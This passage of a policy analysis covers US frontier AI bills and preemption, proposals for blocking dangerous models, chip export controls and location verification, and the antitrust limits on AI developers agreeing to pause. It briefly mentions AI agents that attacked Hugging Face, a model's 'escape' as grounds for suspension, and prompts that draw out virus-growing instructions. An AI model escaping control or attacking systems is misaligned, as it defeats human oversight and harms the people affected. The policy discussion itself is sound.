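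Courts would need a way to decide which law is more protective. Illinois would require a yearly audit of a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over three years, but H.R. 9925 would not, because the developer's spending is under $1 billion. For one with $400 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, the federal bill would be stricter. Trahan's text should specify whether a court compares the laws as a whole, duty by duty, or company by company.

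The tech industry wants a federal standard that states can't exceed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that companies need one standard for all 50 states. His example was age verification laws that conflict with limits on collecting personal data. H.R. 9925 wouldn't solve that problem, because it leaves protecting minors to the states. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The cost of having different frontier laws in different states must be far smaller, because these laws cover only a few rich companies and are largely copied from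 one another.

A better argument for a ceiling is that a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for the whole country without being accountable to voters elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's answer, "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the main state laws as federal law and then preempt the states. That would suit OpenAI, which already has to comply with SB 53 and would avoid stricter versions later.

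Congress changes laws slowly, though, and a ceiling would stop states from responding to new dangers in the meantime. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told the same panel, referring to the June draft's limit, which Keith attributes to the FRONTIER Act. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts. That might work, but it gives companies little they don't already have. Republicans and developers would have received preemption in exchange for accepting federal duties, and Trahan's floor removes most of it.

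### Who may block a model

Three federal proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model, and all three would override at least some state AI laws. They differ on who decides whether to stop a model and what that person must find first.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | The federal government; no agency reported | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
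| Required finding | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | The model is unsafe | A foreseeable, near-term risk of a catastrophe |
| What the government can stop | Development, release or internal use | Release | Release or use |
| When a court is involved | After a final order | If the company challenges the decision | Before any order |
| Text | Introduced in July 2026 | Unpublished | Shared privately with members of Congress |

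Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger is urgent enough. The order lasts up to 45 days. The company can ask the department for a hearing, but courts can hear only constitutional claims against the order until the secretary makes it final. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

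The finding is easier to make than it sounds, because the bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, covering any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on that scale. A "present" catastrophic risk is therefore one that exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. On a literal reading, the secretary could suspend a model merely because it was capable of helping someone build a weapon. But no finding obliges the secretary to issue an order, so a reluctant secretary could do nothing.

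The act would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders under older laws, such as the Defense Production Act. But it could delay the response to an emergency if the Commerce Department is slow to act and another agency understands the emergency better.

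*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises what unnamed aides and other sources said about the Senate draft. The draft would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican leader; Ted Cruz, a Republican who chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who wanted government experts to help test models. They had not agreed on how much power the government should have, so any comparison with the other two texts is provisional.

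Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the model poses a near-term risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and that the risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

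Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement because a judge could be ruling on its own models. It also has reason to want other agencies kept out, since the Defense Department threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against it. Requiring a judge's approval is still a reasonable safeguard against an administration that punishes a developer it dislikes. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but they would need to understand technical evidence just as quickly. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave the decision to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss.

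### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a vote and have the power to subpoena AI companies. Cruz will lose his chairmanship, and Thune will no longer be majority leader. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan's version could pass the House without support from Obernolte or any other Republican.

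She would still need Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills require 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Even if Democrats abolished the filibuster, Trump could veto the bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a floor would not provide. Trump might sign a bill that combined modest federal duties with a ceiling, but Democrats now have less reason to offer him one.

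If neither side gives way, the state laws stay in force. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general offices from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and three other states, so more states may pass frontier laws or enforce them aggressively. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill. Each additional state law will give developers more reason to accept a federal compromise.

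## Export controls on AI chips

Congress is still debating rules for frontier developers, but the executive branch can already decide who gets the chips that train frontier models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department do this without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 the department made it possible for Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to sell some powerful chips to China. In November it limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries.

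### How the controls work

The act commits the United States to restricting exports that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country. The office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, has quoted these words in arguing against recent sales to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and a company that wants to send one to a restricted destination must apply for a licence. The licensing rules still apply after the first sale, so a buyer in Malaysia may need a licence to pass its chips on to someone in China. They also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. This matters because Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

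BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips also need one if they pack a lot of performance into a small area.

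An exporter needs a licence to send a company on the Entity List almost anything the export rules cover, even items that other companies can buy freely. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, according to Lau and colleagues. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. The list works better against a manufacturer with factories than against a smuggler, who can register a new company.

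These controls can change quickly because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary rulemaking procedures. BIS can issue a binding rule first and ask for comments afterwards. Companies can't challenge the rule under the statute they would normally use to sue an agency, but they can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test, and Nvidia designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below a threshold of 2,400 for chips of its kind.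 AMD also developed a chip to comply with the controls, the MI308, according to PC Gamer's *It's not just Nvidia that's looking to cash in* (2025).

The H20 also showed that TPP is an imperfect proxy. The chip is slow at the calculations needed to train a model, but it reads data from memory faster than Nvidia's much more powerful H100. That makes it good at running a finished model, which often depends more on memory than on calculation. The Trump administration restricted the H20 and MI308 in 2025 and reversed the decision that July. By then Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*.

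A threshold for sales to China doesn't help if a company in another country buys the chips and passes them on. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could have bought unlimited chips, and arms-embargoed countries such as China would normally have got none. Every other country would have had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H200s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

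### The H200 decision and the licensing records

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, although the chip's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A BIS rule in January 2026 put this into effect by allowing officials to approve sales case by case. Among other conditions, the buyer must screen its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration argued the chips were generations behind the latest technology, while critics feared they would speed up China's AI industry.

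Licence applications are normally confidential, but the act lets the responsible congressional committees see them. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the act to publish the records on 19 November. They cover applications from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, and Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) give these figures:

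| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All Chinese buyers | 3.4 million | About 880,000 |

These are permissions to ship chips, and none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May. Nvidia later sold some H200s to China, earning $2.4 billion in revenue from them in the three months to October, and then stopped all shipments, including those with licences. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that revenue would represent 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

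The approvals still show how much the department was willing to allow. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since January 2025, but being listed doesn't by itself stop an export. If each of Tencent's 150,000 chips did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. In the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. Nvidia replied that the licences set strict conditions and limited volumes.

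### Whether the government can take a share of the revenue

The January rule also gave the US government 25% of the revenue from these sales, or about $600 million on Nvidia's $2.4 billion. Nvidia and AMD had already agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15% of their Chinese revenue from the H20 and MI308. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to examine whether the government has authority to take this money.

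Charging exporters a fixed share of their sales revenue faces two legal obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act bars the Commerce Department from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from a state. In 1998 the Supreme Court applied the clause to strike down a harbour maintenance charge on exports, because the amount depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the exporter used. A fixed share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods sold, and the government provides no service in return except the licence.

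The administration could defend the August 2025 deal by arguing that the companies had volunteered to pay, but this argument is weak because they couldn't sell the chips without a licence. It could also argue that chips going directly from Taiwan to China were not exports from any US state. That argument is better, at least for chips that never entered the United States.

Under the H200 arrangement, the chips have to pass through the United States for testing, and Trump imposed a 25% tariff on them as they arrive. The Export Clause doesn't limit taxes on imports, so the government has a stronger case than it had in August. A challenger could reply that the chips enter the country only because the licence requires it, and that the tariff exempts chips for American data centres and so falls mostly on goods bound for export. The courts may never settle the question, because it's unclear who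 would bring that challenge. The companies that pay the tariff also get the licences, and ordinary taxpayers usually have no right to sue over such things.

Some former officials object to the policy even if it is legal, because earning money from each approval gives the government a financial reason to grant it, while the statute requires the government to consider national security.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

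Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had long advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer received no product, software or technology.

The rule of 16 November requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power in total to companies from certain countries. These are China, Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 others under American arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates the limit to 758 H200s or 334 of the newer B200s. It would take 758 H200s about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which is far too slow to train a frontier model. The low limit makes it harder to split a large job among many small data centres,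 and the rule also adds together the computing power of centres that share work.

The exporter has to find out who its customer's customers are. If a data centre doesn't provide enough information about them and the exporter ships without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a violation. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is American-owned. The rule doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still try to rent it there.

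The effects were quick. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. Samsung and TSMC also halted some shipments of chips they make for Chinese customers, because another part of the rule limits foreign factories.

The rule's weak point is its legal basis. The act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, but a chip in a Malaysian data centre doesn't move when a Chinese company uses it over the internet. BIS now treats a change to a forbidden use as a kind of transfer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress never passed the bill.

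BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. A company that relied on the bureau's earlier advice could fairly say it had no warning. But it might hesitate to sue, because it will need the bureau's permission to buy more chips.

### Location verification, from research idea to bill

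Licences and customer checks depend on what people tell the government. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described a way for a chip to prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The server times the reply to work out how far away the chip could be.

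Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). If a server in Singapore gets the reply within four milliseconds, the signals have travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. The main weakness is that someone could extract the key and put it in another device near the server while the chip runs in China. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely.

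Legislators from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists the bill's leaders as Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, in the House, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, in the Senate. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required the Commerce Department to mandate, within a year, a mechanism that "permits location verification" on every exported advanced chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

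By June the requirement had become looser. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026) asked for a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Messages from a trusted server would qualify, but so could regular inspections of the data centre or a reliable company's statements that it still has all its chips. The looser requirement is easier to carry out, and an inspection can catch things that a message can't. However, an annual inspection could miss chips that disappear the next day.

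Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, how often to check it and how much certainty to demand. The department may require companies to report a chip that fails the check, but doesn't have to. The first rule can require only techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. The department could add better techniques in later years, or waive the whole requirement if it burdened American companies too much and certain other conditions were met.

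The text does not direct the department to require a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely, or a location check that needs hardware changes. But it does not ban them either, and the department might claim the power to require them under its existing authority. The requirement for a mechanism also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy chips without one from an American dealer.

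The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to write the rules, process licences and find unlicensed exporters, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That seems very little for tracking chips around the world, and Congress would still have to provide the money.

Nvidia and other companies had objected through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. That objection became much harder to sustain on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia software that can track a chip's location for government audits.

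### Whether the bills entered the annual defence bill

Huizenga offered his text as an amendment to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Supporters of chip controls had tried this before with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the measure removed from that year's bill.

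On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding the Chip Security Act and two related bills. Eastland reports this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources who said the bills had changed very little. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text. Both chambers still had to pass it and Trump had to sign it, so the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but could still change.

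Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would limit the president's freedom to repeat the H200 decision. Eastland says it would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would permanently ban selling or renting the most advanced chips to China. Either version would put into statute some of the controls that now depend on BIS, and the provisions on renting could fill the gap in the legal basis for the November rule.

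The third, the MATCH Act, concerns the machines that make chips. Under it, American officials would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then apply American controls to those countries' companies. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the latest version would allow it with American permission.

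### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure that pushes China to develop its own chips. He said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it loses sales under the controls, but the mechanism is real, since a Chinese designer with a mediocre chip will find more customers if buyers can't get a better one.

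There is also good evidence that Chinese developers lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million older American chips in about six months, though some may have inflated their requests because they expected cuts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 chips that year. Huawei has probably expanded since then, but it would have had to grow enormously to meet that demand.

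DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against export controls than it first appears. The H800s it used were legal when Nvidia designed them, and Saleem reports in *House CCP Committee’s Chair* that the Republican chair of the House committee on China said the H20 had also played "a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. If he is right, the early thresholds were too permissive. However, DeepSeek also made its models unusually efficient, and a chip shortage gives developers a good reason to do that.

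Selling China more chips might not stop it from switching to domestic ones either. The Congressional Research Service points out that Chinese policy already aims at self-reliance and limits foreign companies' market access as domestic companies improve. Washington allowed H200 sales in December 2025, but Beijing didn't let them begin until the following summer. Chinese officials were apparently willing to leave their developers short of chips for a while to protect domestic suppliers.

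The controls probably slow Chinese developers now while making China's domestic chip industry more profitable later. How soon that industry catches up depends heavily on whether it can buy and maintain foreign chipmaking machines, so the MATCH Act matters more than its low profile suggests. American policy has changed so often that nobody has been able to observe the effects of consistent controls. Even a rule that BIS may reverse next year gives Chinese companies a reason to invest in substitutes, and they can stockpile American chips in the meantime.

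## Agreements to slow AI development

The US government uses chip controls to slow AI developers in China. In September 2026, five state legislators and the head of Anthropic asked American developers to agree to slow down as well. Such an agreement raises questions of competition law if it is between companies, and of international law if it is between countries.

### The pacing proposals

On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on developers to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing (MAP) Framework immediately. The legislators, among them Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, had sponsored their states' frontier AI laws. The companies would negotiate the framework together, outsiders would verify it, and it would last until safety work had overtaken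 the race to build more capable models. The statement doesn't set a limit on the pace of development or mention antitrust law.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps that would slow training without stopping it. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

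Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei conceded that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote in which he suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

Each company could instead slow down by itself, as Anthropic has done a little. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Antitrust law barely applies to such decisions, but a rival can use the time to overtake the company that slows down. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to pause for six months, and no developer did. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer could be confident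 that the others would follow.

### Why an agreed pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints, and they have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a plaintiff has to prove the agreement but not that it caused harm, and the court won't consider the companies' reasons. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff has to show harm to competition. The companies can then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

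An agreed pause closely resembles a limit on output, because rivals promise one another not to make or sell something for a time. Felstead thinks a formal agreement risks outright condemnation. Customers can sue for three times their losses, state attorneys general can sue regardless of the federal government's position, and executives can in principle go to prison.

A good motive may not protect an agreement even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' association's rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. Developers defending a pause would have to make nearly the same argument, that competition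 in AI is too dangerous.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, disagrees. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects "ancillary" restraints, which are restrictions that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. For example, two developers might build a test for biological weapons knowledge together and agree not to release a model until it has taken the test. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers hurt their case by talking about a slowdown instead of joint safety protocols that happened to delay releases. He is probably right about the wording, but a judge would still ask whether the testing needed the delay. If the test takes two weeks and the companies agree to wait six months, the other five and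 a half months are a pause that the testing doesn't need.

Four subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed class action, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement exists. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of Amodei's plan within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*), but praising a rival's essay doesn't create a contract. Private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could be better evidence, depending on what the companies discussed.

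Even an offer that nobody accepts carries some legal risk. In 2006 the FTC charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive signaled on a public call with investors how the company would price if its rival cooperated. Anthropic made an offer of similar form, though for an entirely different purpose, when it said in June 2026 that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

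### A standard, a test and a pause

The risk depends heavily on what the companies promise one another.

| | Joint safety standard | Shared testing protocol | Agreed pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | Take the same minimum precautions | Run the same tests and share technical results | Stop training or releasing certain models |
| Likely treatment | Rule of reason | Rule of reason | Possibly condemned outright |
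| Benefit a court could count | Customers can trust the product | Better tests at lower cost | Unclear, because safety alone may not count |
| What would make it worse | Excluding rivals, or agreeing not to exceed the standard | Sharing release dates or business plans | Applying it to models that pose no particular danger |

A joint standard is the safest of these options in theory, but companies have abused standards before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. A plastic conduit manufacturer won an antitrust verdict, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1988. Companies can also agree not to exceed a standard. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the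 law required. AI developers could get into the same trouble by promising not to add safeguards beyond the joint standard.

Shared testing is easy to defend as long as the companies share safety findings and not release plans. If one developer finds a prompt that makes models reveal how to grow a virus, telling the others helps them fix their own models. But if it also tells them when it plans to release its next model, they can use that to decide how hard they need to compete.

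Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead finds little antitrust risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and a great deal if they all sign a contract. In an intermediate version, each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which orders the pauses. A court might be more sympathetic to this arrangement, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The features that make a pause work, such as binding commitments, notices, checks and penalties, also prove that the companies had an agreement.

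In 2021, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at LawAI, looked for a form of agreement that courts might not condemn outright. Courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to the ethical rules of professions such as medicine. O'Keefe argued that they might do the same if a professional body for AI engineers forbade its members to build unsafe AI, provided that the rule corrected a market failure and did not directly affect price or output. He claimed only that the argument was plausible. It fits a safety standard much better than a pause, which directly affects output.

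### The lawful routes

The quickest formal route is a business review letter. A company describes its plan in writing, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These answers can take months, but in 2020 the two agencies promised to answer some proposals about Covid-19 within a week. A letter would probably be enough for a testing protocol, but it would give a pause little protection, because the department can change its mind and customers or states can still sue.

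The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research and standards bodies some antitrust protection. It guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. But the act does not cover agreements that restrict what members may sell or what other research they may do, so a pause falls outside it. Its protection for standards organisations also does not extend to the companies that take part. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies are working on an industry standards body, and they would need to take this limit into account.

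A statutory exemption would protect companies from private suits too. The Defense Production Act already contains a version of one, which gives companies a legal defence for voluntary agreements that help national defence. The government must sponsor the agreement, and the attorney general must find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. The Trump administration used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies for the pandemic. Using it for AI would require the president to decide that the danger is real, but Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

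The last route is a government order, which Felstead considers the cleanest. If a statute makes every developer stop at a certain capability, a developer that stops is obeying the law and hasn't conspired with anyone. Amodei (2026) moved in this direction on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a federal law with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes one element, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Companies may lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to joint requests to a legislature.

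States can also use this route. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell, because the Sherman Act does not forbid restraints that a state itself imposes. The state must clearly adopt the policy and supervise any private companies that carry it out. Wiener and his colleagues could therefore introduce a bill requiring what they asked the developers to promise, although Congress might preempt it and developers might challenge it under the dormant Commerce Clause.

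### Who has asked for protection

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, complained that people had discussed an antitrust waiver for years but nobody had drafted the letter. He wanted someone to write it and send it to the head of the Antitrust Division to sign. He said the risk of prosecution gave companies a convenient excuse not to discuss minimum safety standards, particularly a company like Google that was already fighting antitrust cases, though they did not greatly fear being prosecuted for it.

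Developers have since made the request, but few details are public. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver but that the companies could work together on safety without one.

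Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI safety collaboration. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and promised a meeting to any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

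Kanter's answer is persuasive for standards and tests, but Amodei had asked about limits on the pace of development. The Justice Department has a useful precedent only for standards and tests, which are the easier question. In 2014, it and the FTC announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as malware signatures, without breaking antitrust law. That policy gives little assurance to companies that want to agree on release dates.

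By June 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions raised AI safety. In October the department was reportedly considering new guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and they were still asking for guidance in mid-November. Most of them opposed an antitrust exemption. One noted a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another warned that if agencies excused a pause for safety reasons, they would soon face requests to excuse other agreements for other good causes.

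That is a strong argument against a general exemption, but a weaker one against a narrow exemption with a trigger, an end date and a government official in charge. The guidance most experts prefer can't stop a class action. Developers that only want to test models together should ask for a business review letter now. Those that want to agree on a pause need either an act of Congress or a president willing to use the Defense Production Act.

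### The White House accord

The accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump on 29 September does not provide that protection. *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, describes a 308-word document under which each company should monitor its models, empower an internal team to verify its controls, accept an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord uses "should" throughout and has no deadlines, penalties or named auditors.

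The accord has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is neither a statute nor an order to the companies, so no agency can fine a signatory merely for ignoring it. It also contains no request to slow AI development, and it would not shield companies from antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to do so. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme on the grounds that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

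The accord could still have indirect effects. A company that publicly claims to follow it but doesn't might face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. The text also says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", so a future Congress could use it as a first draft.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

American law offers three main forms for an agreement with another country.

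| | Treaty | Executive agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American approval | Two-thirds of the Senate | Majorities in both chambers, or the president alone within existing powers | The president alone |
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access for inspectors to private data centres | Congress can compel it by statute | Congress can compel it by statute | Mostly depends on companies' consent |
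| Arms control example | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | The 1972 interim agreement on strategic missiles | The 2015 Iran nuclear deal |

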